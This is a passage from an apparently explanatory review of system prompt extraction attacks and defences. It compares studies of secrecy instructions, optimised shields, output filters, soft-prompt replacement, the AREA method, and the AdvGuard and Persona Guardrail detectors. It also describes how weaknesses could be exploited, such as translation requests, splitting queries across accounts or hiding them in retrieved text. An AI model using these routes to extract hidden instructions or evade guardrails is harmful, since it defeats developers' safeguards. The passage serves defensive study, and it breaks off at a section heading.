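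Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers could still extract a lot, because every score stayed above 0.5. This is hard to judge, since replies can score well above zero without any leak. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) compared system prompts with replies from a model that had never seen them, and the replies still scored 73 out of 100. They used different software to compute similarity, so their figure can't be applied to JustAsk. But if such replies would have scored 0.4 in the JustAsk test, the long instruction would have removed about 41% of the similarity that came from the leak, instead of 18%.

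A year earlier, Das, Amini and Wu (May 2025) had found much larger effects in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, using a framework called SPE-LLM. They ran three fixed attacks on five models, using three collections of system prompts. The attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 succeeded 29% to 99% of the time without a defence, and never with a protective instruction. The instruction also worked fairly well on Llama-3, where the attacks succeeded at most 16.5% of the time. On Gemma-2, however, they still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time, and on Falcon-3 the rate ranged from 1% to 79% depending on the collection.

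Some of these figures look odd because, for each model and collection, the rate with the instruction is identical to two decimal places for all three attacks. That would be surprising if the researchers had measured each attack separately. Their references for Gemma-2 also point to TxGemma, a version adapted for drug development, which may follow general instructions less well. Das and colleagues conclude that instructions alone may not be enough.

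#### Models, attacks or metrics

The two studies measure success very differently, so their differing results could describe similar outcomes. SPE-LLM counts an extraction as successful only if its similarity to the real prompt is at least 0.9. None of JustAsk's average scores reached 0.9, even without a defence. If an attacker recovered most of the shop assistant's rules in different words, the extraction would score highly in JustAsk but might count as a failure in SPE-LLM.

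Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested a plain secrecy line on three models and measured attack success in two ways. One measure requires a near-verbatim copy of the prompt. The other uses a language model to judge whether the reply contains a paraphrase of it. The table shows the average attack success rate without and with the line for two of their attack sets, using prompts from a dataset that Das and colleagues also used.

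| Model | Attacks | Near-verbatim copy | Judged a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Polite requests | 0% → 0% | 54% → 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | Raccoon | 2% → 0% | 42% → 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Polite requests | 26% → 3% | 78% → 47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Raccoon | 61% → 49% | 59% → 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Polite requests | 0% → 0% | 32% → 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Raccoon | 15% → 1% | 27% → 11% |

All three explanations seem to be partly right. On GPT-5-mini, polite requests produced no near-verbatim copies of the prompt, but the judge found leaks in 40% of cases even with the secrecy line. On GPT-4.1-mini, the line stopped most verbatim leaks from polite requests but few from Raccoon's attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, Raccoon's attacks almost never produced a verbatim copy once the line was added.

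JustAsk also adapts to a model's replies, whereas the attacks in SPE-LLM stay the same. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a simple instruction greatly weakened every attack tested, but none of those attacks was designed to get past a defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

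An instruction to keep the prompt secret is still worth adding, since it takes almost no effort and stops some attacks. It may work better on the newest frontier models, most of which did not reveal their secret in the October 2026 audit by Serpa and colleagues.

### Attention drift

In June 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why these instructions fail. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much information it takes from that token. Yang and colleagues found that in successful extractions the model gives little weight to the protective instruction and much more to the attacker's query, a pattern they call attention drift.

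They measured it with a ratio:

$$\text{defence attention ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on the protective instruction's tokens, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average on the query's tokens. A ratio of 0.5 means the two get equal attention per token. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 extraction queries and 100 protective instructions, which gave 200,000 tests on each of three small open models. The ratio tended to be lower when the extraction succeeded, and this difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

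To find where the difference arises, they followed the calculation that produces the weights. The model first gives each earlier token a score $z_i$ for how well it matches what the model is about to write. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, one from the query and one from the secrecy line. If their scores are equal, each gets 50% of the attention. If the query token's score is higher by 2, it gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%, and the secrecy token gets about 12%. Softmax can therefore turn a moderate gap in scores into a large gap in attention.

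Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups of tokens before the scores were computed, a clear difference in the scores, and a much larger one after softmax. They suggest that the query scores higher because the model is preparing to answer it, so the query's words better match what comes next.

However, the gaps they report are much smaller than 2. Among tokens with non-negative scores, which they argue get nearly all the attention, the query's average is only about 0.1 higher. The query also has a larger share of these tokens. Putting both differences into the paper's approximate formula gives the query about 55% of the attention per token on the two Llama models and 62% on Mistral, which is a fairly mild tilt. A few tokens with very high scores could account for a stronger drift, but the reported averages would hide them.

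The evidence that attention drift causes successful attacks is also correlational. A model that is about to comply with a request would probably attend to it more anyway, so drift could result from whatever makes the model comply. Yang and colleagues call drift a "root cause" in some places and only "closely associated" with successful attacks in others, and the weaker description fits the measurements better. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more direct kind of experiment, which changes a model's activations along a direction that seems to encode not referring to the system prompt, but the experiment doesn't test attention drift.

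### Adding an optimised shield

Jawad and Brunel's method, PSM (Prompt Sensitivity Minimization), searches for a better secrecy line. It leaves the developer's prompt as it is and adds a short text after it, called a shield. The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate shields.
2. The system tries each shield against 50 extraction queries and a set of ordinary questions.
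3. It shows the language model the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones.
4. It repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

Lower scores are better:

$$\text{score} = \text{leakage} + 100 \times \max(0,\ 0.9 - \text{usefulness})$$

The leakage term depends mostly on the queries that extract the most text, so a shield can't score well by stopping only the weaker queries. Usefulness is 1 if the answers to ordinary questions are as close to reference answers as they were without the shield. A shield that lowers usefulness to 0.85 gets a penalty of 5, which outweighs any possible reduction in leakage.

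The shields did much better than the plain secrecy line. On GPT-4.1-mini, they cut the judged success rate of Raccoon's attacks from 59% to 5%, while the plain line cut it only to 51%. With the shields, the highest average success rate across all the models and attack sets was 13%. The search had not used any of these attacks. Usefulness stayed at about its original level or rose.

However, nobody tried to adapt an attack to a finished shield. The results are also averages over many queries, which can hide a few very effective ones. Raccoon's set had 59 queries, so an average of 5% could mean that three of them work every time and the rest never do.

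PSM needs only ordinary API access, so a developer can use it with a commercial model. The search takes many requests, but afterwards the only overhead is a slightly longer prompt.

### Checking the reply

A developer can check the model's reply before the user sees it, instead of relying on the model to refuse. The simplest check looks for copied text. Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it cut the judged success rate of Raccoon's attacks from 59% to 3%. The rate was 48% when the same attacks also asked for the answer in another language, because a translation shares few word sequences with the original. PSM's shield kept the rate for these translation attacks to 6%.

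A filter can work very well when the text it must block is specified exactly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, output filtering was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That test used specific secrets placed in the prompt, which are probably easier to recognise than the meaning of a paragraph. A filter could reliably catch the shopkeeper's password but miss a loose description of the discount rules.

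Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to catch paraphrases and translations as well. It doesn't compare words. It estimates how much a reply depends on the system prompt, using the average log probability of the reply's tokens:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid p, q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's query and $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply. A reply that recites the prompt gets a high value because each token is easy to predict given the original. Before deployment, the provider collects the values for many replies written with the prompt and many written without it. PromptKeeper then checks which group a new reply fits better. The provider chooses what share of leaks to tolerate, and Jiang and colleagues mostly set this at 5%.

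If a reply seems to leak, PromptKeeper replaces it with one written under a dummy prompt, which has a similar length but contains only general instructions. Refusing would be simpler, but a refusal could itself leak information. If the shop assistant went silent only when a reply mentioned the real discount threshold, a customer could test guesses until a reply was withheld. Jiang and colleagues recovered an email assistant's hidden word limit this way when the defence blocked leaking replies, but the method failed when the defence rewrote them instead.

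In the main test of PromptKeeper on Llama-3.1 8B, extraction queries produced text with an average similarity of 91.0 to the real prompt when there was no defence. Adding an instruction to keep the prompt secret lowered this only to 90.0, while PromptKeeper lowered it to 73.1, about the same as for a model without the prompt.

PromptKeeper was also tested against attempts to reconstruct the prompt from answers to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can help with, which a model has no reason to refuse. It lowered the similarity between the reconstructed and real prompts from 90.9 to 85.0. A model without the prompt scored 83.0, so PromptKeeper removed most of the leak.

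PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply. A company that runs its own model has these probabilities, but many commercial APIs provide only some of them.

### Replacing the text with vectors

*You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can't fully stop a model from repeating its prompt, because summarising and quoting depend on the same ability. The paper proposes removing the prompt from the model's input text. Its method, SysVec, trains a vector (a list of numbers) to have the same effect as the prompt and adds it to the model's middle-layer activations. Wu and colleagues, who saw a model repeat a protective rule during a many-shot attack, also recommended considering changes to the model's activations where secrecy matters.

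*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptObfuscation, which replaces the system prompt at the model's input. A model normally turns each token into a vector before processing it. PromptObfuscation instead supplies a "soft prompt", a sequence of learned vectors that need not correspond to any words. An attacker who got the model to repeat its instructions would not get the original text.

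Both methods need access to the model's weights for training, and they need software that can insert the vectors when the model runs. A developer who uses a model through an ordinary API has neither. PromptObfuscation can also produce a replacement made of normal tokens, which is easier to deploy.

Hiding the prompt's text doesn't hide the behaviour it produces. The shop assistant still has to quote the right prices, so a customer who asks about orders of different sizes can work out where the discount starts. More generally, Jiang and colleagues say that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model.

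### Protection and usability in LeakBench

Cao and colleagues report that SysVec improves instruction-following, and Pape and colleagues report that PromptObfuscation keeps the utility of the original prompt. Yang and colleagues found otherwise when they compared seven defences on their own benchmark, LeakBench, which has 50 system prompts, 200 extraction queries for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions.

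Four of the seven defences change only the prompt's text. They insert random words, put a long meaningless passage first, add a decoy prompt, or limit how long a passage the model may refer to. The other three are PromptKeeper, PromptObfuscation and SysVec. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, along with those for a plain secrecy instruction and AREA, the researchers' own method, which they tested in the same way. GPT-4.1 rated leakage, response quality and consistency from 1 to 10. Low scores are better for leakage, and high scores are better for the other two. Response quality includes how well the reply follows the system prompt, and consistency is how closely the reply matches the one given without a defence.

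| Defence | Access needed | Leakage | Response quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Prompt text | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random insertion | Prompt text | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Meaningless prefix | Prompt text | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Decoy prompt | Prompt text | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Limit on passage length | Prompt text | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | Token probabilities | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
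| PromptObfuscation | Model weights | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | Model weights and middle layers | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | Model weights | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The defences that change only the prompt's text kept the application useful but leaked a lot. Replacing the text with vectors almost eliminated leakage but made the replies much worse. The same pattern appeared on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although PromptObfuscation could not run on Mistral.

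PromptKeeper did worst on the model in the table, where it leaked about as much as the text-only defences and still reduced response quality. This is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had found almost no leakage on the same model. On the other two models its leakage score was about 2.6, but response quality was only 4.0 and 4.5. Yang and colleagues think PromptKeeper replaces many harmless replies because its statistical test works poorly when ordinary replies vary a lot. The design may also contribute, since the test looks for replies that depend on the system prompt, and good replies depend on it too.

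Yang and colleagues attribute the poor responses with vectors to training on a limited set of examples, which can't cover everything a complicated prompt does. They trained PromptObfuscation on general-knowledge questions, as its developers did in their case study. Training on questions about the application's task might preserve more of its behaviour.

### AREA

AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring) keeps the system prompt and its secrecy instruction as text and adds a soft prompt of eight vectors after them. The vectors have to carry much less information than in SysVec or PromptObfuscation, because the model can still read the original rules. Training adjusts only these vectors, with three goals:

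- The first token of the reply should attend more to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message.
- The model should answer extraction queries with a fixed refusal sentence that the instruction specifies.
- Answers to ordinary questions should stay close to what they were without the defence.

AREA leaked slightly more than the other vector methods in the table but kept most of the application's usefulness. Yang and colleagues report an average usability gain of more than 33% over those methods. Training took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the alternatives. In tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, AREA again had the best balance of protection and usability. That ranking weights protection and usability equally, so a developer who cared only about secrecy might still choose SysVec.

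AREA also provides a partial test of attention drift, because it changes attention deliberately. Removing the attention goal from training weakened protection, and the model sometimes refused and then complied in the same reply. Eight random vectors had almost no effect, so the benefit doesn't come just from adding something after the instruction. These results are some evidence that attention matters causally. But removing the refusal goal weakened protection even more, so much of AREA's success may come from ordinary training to refuse.

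Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against adaptive attackers. Leakage rose slightly when an attacker could send up to 500 queries, revising them using only the model's replies. In a harsher test, the researchers used the real prompt to select the most successful of these attempts, which a real attacker couldn't do. The leaked text's similarity to the prompt was then about 0.67, compared with 0.13 in the standard test. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase or general description. This could still help an attacker, since a paraphrase of the system prompt was enough to get past a refusal in the GPT-4V study. Training AREA with less emphasis on usability restored much of the protection.

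A platform that runs its own models could use AREA, but someone who only uses a model through an API usually could not. Even the researchers had to convert the vectors to ordinary tokens for their case study, because their agent-building software didn't accept soft prompts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The reported tests of PSM, PromptKeeper, PromptObfuscation, SysVec and AREA cover extraction and ordinary usefulness. They do not measure whether the defences make the model easier or harder to jailbreak into giving harmful answers, and Jawad and Brunel leave jailbreaks to future work. Several of the attack sets use jailbreak techniques to extract the prompt, so the results are relevant to whether a bypass exposes it.

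Defences against prompt injection may not protect against prompt extraction. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection, on LeakBench's extraction queries, and it caught only 38.3% of them. Many extraction queries look like harmless requests and don't try to override any instructions. Cao and colleagues suggest that SecAlign, a training method that protects users from instructions planted in documents and web pages, could make a model more vulnerable to extraction. SecAlign trains the model to follow the user's intent more closely, but in an extraction attack the user is the attacker.

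Replacing the prompt with vectors could make some bypasses easier. If the vectors lose some of the shopkeeper's rules, the assistant might hide the discount threshold but still give the discount to someone who doesn't qualify. In the AREA case study, PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a simple persona, but an agent with many complicated rules became much less consistent. The case study used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could have exploited the missing rules.

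## Defences around the model

A check outside the model can still work after the model's own refusal has failed, because a jailbreak changes only what the model writes. If a customer persuades the shop assistant to promise everything for a dollar, a checkout that calculates prices itself will still charge the normal amount.

How well this works depends on whether the check is ordinary software or another model. Persuasive wording has no effect on ordinary software that looks up a customer's account, but many guardrails are themselves language models or text classifiers, which an attacker can also get past with the right wording. Suppose an attack gets past the model 10% of the time and past the guardrail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, it would get past both 0.5% of the time. But a disguise that works on one will often work on the other, so the true figure could be anything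 up to 5%.

Most checks also block only some steps of a combined attack. The table includes two systems published in October 2026: AdvGuard, a detector from Nayan and colleagues, and Persona Guardrail, the Uber system that still blocked most attacks from models that knew its rules.

| Defence | What it examines | Link it can break | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | The user's messages, singly and as a group | The extraction query, before the model reads it | Instructions in retrieved text; extraction split between accounts |
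| Persona Guardrail's input check | Each message | Extraction queries and harmful requests, before the agent reads them | Requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Persona Guardrail's output check | Each final reply | Disclosure or harmful output, after a refusal has failed | Actions the agent takes before it replies |
| Permission checks in ordinary software | The user's account and the requested action | The step from a successful bypass to real damage | Disclosure itself |
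| Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Nothing at run time | The step from disclosure to a later attack | Rules the model must read to do its job |

### AdvGuard

AdvGuard checks each user message before it reaches the model. It works without access to the system prompt, the replies or the model's internals, so a developer can use it with a commercial API. This lack of access also means it can't detect whether anything has leaked, only whether a message looks like part of an extraction attempt.

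Some attempts are hard to spot in a single message. A question about an assistant's guidelines is usually harmless, and so is a request for more precise wording, but a long series of such messages starts to look like extraction. AdvGuard therefore has three stages:

1. **A check on each message.** A small language model, fine-tuned on extraction queries, gives the message a risk score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks anything above 0.8.
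2. **A graph of the session.** AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. It then looks for groups of linked messages with an unusually high total similarity.
3. **A classifier over the graph.** A neural network trained on labelled examples decides whether the group looks like an attack. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

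In the second stage, the score for a group $C$ is the sum of the similarities $w_{ij}$ between its linked messages:

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

A high score doesn't prove there is an attack, since someone revising a cover letter also sends many similar messages. The classifier in the third stage also uses the group's shape. It can distinguish a chain, in which each message resembles the one before, from a star, in which four messages all resemble a fifth, even though four equally strong links give both the same score.

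#### Detection results

To test AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues mixed four kinds of attack into five collections of ordinary messages, with one attack message for every nine ordinary ones. AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attack messages, with a false positive rate of at most 3.40%. In multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack message, with false positive rates of 1.34% to 3.42%.

AdvGuard's largest advantage over existing tools was against LeakAgent, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's messages, compared with about 35% for Meta's PromptGuard and 72% for LLM Guard. This comparison somewhat favours AdvGuard, because the other two are general-purpose detectors that the researchers used without tuning.

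A false positive rate of 3.4% could be a serious problem in a service where attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 34 false alarms for every attack. An innocent customer also loses the rest of the session if the third stage makes a mistake. However, the rate was below 1% in most of the tests on single messages. The exception was a collection of maths problems, perhaps because they resemble one another.

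#### Leakage under adaptive attack

The researchers then put AdvGuard in front of four open models and attacked them with LeakAgent and PLeak, the optimiser designed for extraction. Both attacks could use earlier replies to choose later queries.

| Measure of leakage | No defence | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the prompt | 73–95% | 0–1% |
| Reply contains the whole prompt | 74–98% | 1–9% |

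PromptKeeper and PromptObfuscation reduced leakage by about as much, but they need more access to the model or its replies. The four models also represent current products poorly, and one of them was GPT-2, from 2019.

The attackers adapted to the model's replies but were not designed to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew about the graph could try to make each query look different from the last. Nayan and colleagues accept that varied or disguised wording could weaken detection, but argue that this would also force the attacker to send more queries. All the test messages were in English, so the results don't show how well AdvGuard would handle an attacker who switches languages.

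#### Short attacks

The graph helps only against long attacks. The second and third stages examine a group only once it has at least 30 related messages, because smaller groups gave poor results. With a minimum of ten, recall in one test was only 62%. Most of the successful extractions in the October 2026 audit by Serpa and colleagues took a single message, so only AdvGuard's first stage could have stopped them.

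The first stage's detection rate depends on the attack. It caught 95% to 99.7% of messages from five collections that included many overt requests for the system prompt. In another test, which focused on attacks spread over many messages, it caught only 69%, with false positive rates of up to 18.3%. An attacker who can succeed in fewer than 30 subtle messages therefore faces a much weaker defence than the overall results suggest.

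The recall figures for PLeak may be too high for a related reason. PLeak develops its queries on the attacker's own model, so a real target would receive only the finished ones. In the detection tests, the researchers sent the target all the candidate queries, which gave AdvGuard many more related messages to analyse.

#### What AdvGuard leaves out

Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks in which several accounts work together. AdvGuard builds a separate graph for each session, so an attacker who sent 20 messages from each of ten accounts would not reach the 30-message minimum in any session.

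They also exclude attacks through retrieved text. An extraction query hidden in a web page reaches the model without passing through AdvGuard, which reads only what the user types.

AdvGuard is also not a general jailbreak detector. In a side test it caught 93.7% of jailbreak messages but blocked 10.1% of harmless ones, which is probably too many for most applications. This matters for combined attacks because someone who had already extracted the prompt, for example from a coding agent on their own computer, could attempt the jailbreak without sending AdvGuard any extraction queries.

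### Persona Guardrail

Persona Guardrail compares each message with a list of the agent's intended tasks. A ride-booking assistant, for example, doesn't need to recite its instructions or explain how to make a bomb. The same list can therefore rule out both extraction attempts and harmful requests, and the guardrail doesn't have to recognise the attacker's technique.

A language model reads the agent's code, tools and prompts and drafts the list of permitted uses. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, so developers can find legitimate requests that the draft missed. A person must approve every change before it takes effect.

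The guardrail is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that reads the list and the message and outputs a single token, allow or block. It runs once before the agent receives the message and again before the user receives the reply. The second check can still block a jailbreak that fooled both the input check and the agent, because the reply also has to look like something a ride-booking assistant would write.

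#### Accuracy

Pal and colleagues tested the guardrail on PAGE, a benchmark they built that covers four fictional agents for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main test had 2,000 messages and replies, and the guardrail should have blocked about half of them. Those it should have blocked included attacks, harmful requests, and harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a hotel.

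| What the guardrail received | Overall accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| List of allowed purposes | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Refined list of allowed purposes | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| List of forbidden purposes | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
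| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

The refined list cut wrong approvals from 249 to 47, and about 180 of the 202 it eliminated were harmless requests outside the agent's job. Missed attacks fell from about 37 to 15, which is still a useful gain, but the headline figures mainly show that the guardrail got better at keeping an agent on topic.

The researchers refined the list by studying its mistakes on the same messages, which could have inflated the result. To check, they refined it on one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other, where accuracy was still 96.0%.

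The list of forbidden purposes did badly on its own because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Using both lists caught more attacks than using the allowed list alone, but it more than doubled the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail blocked. Pal and colleagues prefer the allowed list alone, though a bank might reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

#### How much of this applies to extraction

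The case for using Persona Guardrail against extraction depends more on its design than on these results. Pal and colleagues name prompt extraction as one of the threats it should stop, but none of PAGE's six attack families involves extracting the system prompt. The 95.9% therefore doesn't show how many extraction queries the guardrail would catch.

A topic list would probably work best for agents with narrow jobs. A request to translate the instructions into French, the most productive technique in the October audit, looks out of place in a ride-booking app but ordinary in a translation assistant. A general-purpose chatbot has even fewer topics that a list could exclude.

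Combining a legitimate request with a forbidden one is an obvious way to disguise an extraction query. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of such messages.

#### Speed and real traffic

Every message has to wait for the guardrail, so Uber wanted an answer within about 100 milliseconds, which ruled out some stronger options. In the test Uber used to choose a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly approved 15% of attacks, while the related Qwen3-VL-30B approved only 7%. But Qwen3-VL-30B took 150 milliseconds instead of 95 and blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

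Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. They don't give the counts behind these rates. The system also rejects prompts of more than 4,096 tokens, about 2.1% of its traffic, without classifying them. If most of those prompts are legitimate, these rejections alone block more than 1% of legitimate messages, so the reported rate can't include them.

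Persona Guardrail checks each message without the rest of the conversation, so an attacker could extract a prompt in pieces that each look harmless. AdvGuard is better suited to this kind of attack, and running both might cover some of the gaps in each, but nobody seems to have tested them together. Persona Guardrail also doesn't inspect an agent's tool calls. If a poisoned document made the agent email its instructions to an attacker, the final reply to the user could still look normal.

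### Designing for disclosure

Developers can also reduce the harm a leak would do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that "the system prompt should not be considered a secret" and that developers shouldn't use it as a security control.

Passwords and access keys are the simplest case. Developers should keep them in systems that the model can't read directly. A travel-planning application in the survey by Yang and colleagues had a key for a mapping service in its prompt, so the key leaked with the prompt.

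Access rules need a different solution, because hiding them doesn't enforce them. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who learns the limit might look for a way around it, but the leak is dangerous only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce the limit. If the bank's own software rejects transactions over the limit, neither a leak nor a jailbreak can raise it. OWASP also recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with only the permissions it requires.

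The shopkeeper could do the same by moving the discount rules into the shop's pricing software. The assistant would send it an order and receive a price without reading the rules. The rules still wouldn't be completely secret because, as OWASP points out, people can infer many of an application's restrictions by using it.

#### The 2026 entry

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extended it to cover all text that is given to the model but hidden from the user, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. It also advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this text.

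A small experiment shows why the wider scope makes sense. Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, put the same invented policy in four places: a system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note and a tool description. A version of Google's Gemma 4 received five extraction requests for each placement and correctly gave at least two of the policy's three main facts in 19 of its 20 replies.

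Only ten of the replies contained the policy's secret code exactly as written. Nine others leaked it with extra backslashes, a formatting quirk that a person would hardly notice. An output filter that looked only for the exact code would have let all nine through.

OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context exposure describes it as an amplifier of other attacks, since leaked rules can, for example, help an attacker target a prompt injection. This is close to the claim that disclosure makes later bypasses easier, but it adds no experimental evidence. OWASP ranked hidden context exposure eighth, basing three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on data from public records of 7,714 incidents.

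The new edition applies the same thinking to prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* adds that developers should give the model only the tools each task needs and keep hints about permissions out of the tool descriptions.

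#### A leak that bypassed the model

Ordinary software flaws can also expose a system prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026) describes one in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models. When a regular user logged in, the program requested a list of available models, and the response included the system prompts that administrators had written for those models.

The prompts leaked without anyone sending the model a message, so neither a better refusal nor a guardrail on the chat would have prevented the leak. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (6.5 out of 10) and treats the disclosure as a breach of confidentiality in itself. This is stricter than OWASP's view that severity depends mostly on what the prompts contain.

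### Should developers publish their prompts?

Anthropic and xAI publish at least part of their system prompts. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* contrasted Anthropic's promise to do so with the common view of prompts as a product's "secret sauce". For each current model, Anthropic now publishes a version of the prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

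Publishing system prompts can help users as well as researchers. Willison treats Claude's published prompts as documentation and regrets that they leave out the tool descriptions, which may be more useful than the prompts for learning to use Claude well.

The case against publishing system prompts is stronger for companies that don't make their own models. Anthropic can publish a prompt without enabling competitors to copy its product, because most of the value is in the model. A custom GPT developer uses the same model as everyone else, so the prompt may be most of what makes the product different. Nayan and colleagues accordingly treat system prompts as assets that can contain proprietary instructions.

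When the system prompt's instructions are themselves valuable, a developer can't protect them by moving them elsewhere, because the model has to read them to follow them. That developer has more reason than most to use an output filter or learned protections that replace the text with vectors, even if the replies get somewhat worse.

Prompts can also contain defence rules that would help an attacker. Uber published Persona Guardrail's design, the name of its underlying model and the lists for PAGE's four fictional agents, but withheld the guardrail's production prompt. Pal and colleagues cite security and proprietary details as the reasons.

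Keeping a system prompt private is consistent with OWASP's advice, which is about what a developer should rely on. A company can do so and still make sure that a leak wouldn't give anyone access to money or customer data. The secrecy might then slow an attacker down, and it has little downside as long as preserving it doesn't make the product much worse.

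## How to evaluate combined attacks

Separate scores for jailbreaks and disclosure don't show how often an attack achieves both. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials against the shop assistant, each containing a refusal bypass and an extraction query, and gets these invented results:

| | Disclosure | No disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass worked | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Bypass failed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
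| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The bypass worked in 20% of trials. Disclosure occurred in 60% of those trials and in 10% of the rest, which is also 20% overall. Someone who saw only the two scores of 20% might assume that the outcomes were independent, multiply the scores and expect both to occur in 4% of trials. Both actually occurred in 12%, three times as often. Two scores of 20% are compatible with any joint rate from 0% to 20%.

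The 12% joint rate could occur even if the bypass had no effect on disclosure. Suppose a third of the trials ran on a weak model where the bypass and the extraction each worked 60% of the time, independently of each other, and the rest ran on a strong model where neither ever worked. The expected results would exactly match the table. A tester should therefore report the joint rate for each model separately.

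It can also be hard to tell whether the bypass worked. If the tester takes disclosure as proof that it did, the two outcomes are linked by definition. The tester can instead give the assistant a second, harmless rule, such as never naming an invented product, and count the bypass as successful if the assistant breaks that rule. But a bypass might break one rule and leave the other intact. It is simpler to control whether an attack includes a bypass and measure only disclosure.

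### A test with four conditions

The tester sends the assistant four kinds of message and records how often each leads to disclosure. The rates below are again invented.

| Condition | Symbol | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (an ordinary request) | $p_{00}$ | 1% |
| Bypass only | $p_{10}$ | 3% |
| Extraction query only | $p_{01}$ | 10% |
| Both | $p_{11}$ | 30% |

The interaction is

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 30 - 3 - 10 + 1 = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

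Adding the bypass to an ordinary request raises disclosure by 2 points, while adding it to an extraction query raises disclosure by 20 points. The interaction is the difference between these effects, or 18 points. A positive value means the combination does more than the two separate effects added together. A negative value means it does less, which could happen if the combined message is too complicated for the model to follow.

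For a developer, the simpler difference $p_{11} - p_{01}$ may matter more, because it measures the extra leaks a bypass causes when someone is already trying to extract the prompt.

Whether the attacks interact also depends on whether the tester compares differences or ratios. In this example, the bypass triples the disclosure rate with or without an extraction query, so the ratios show no interaction. Differences seem more useful for security because they measure additional leaks, but the tester should choose before seeing the results.

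Very high or low success rates can hide an effect. If the extraction query alone worked 90% of the time, the interaction in this example could not exceed 8 points even if the combination always worked. This is a problem for tests on undefended models, which often leak their prompts when asked. If every condition scores close to zero, the tester needs stronger attacks to learn anything about the combination.

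#### Keeping the conditions comparable

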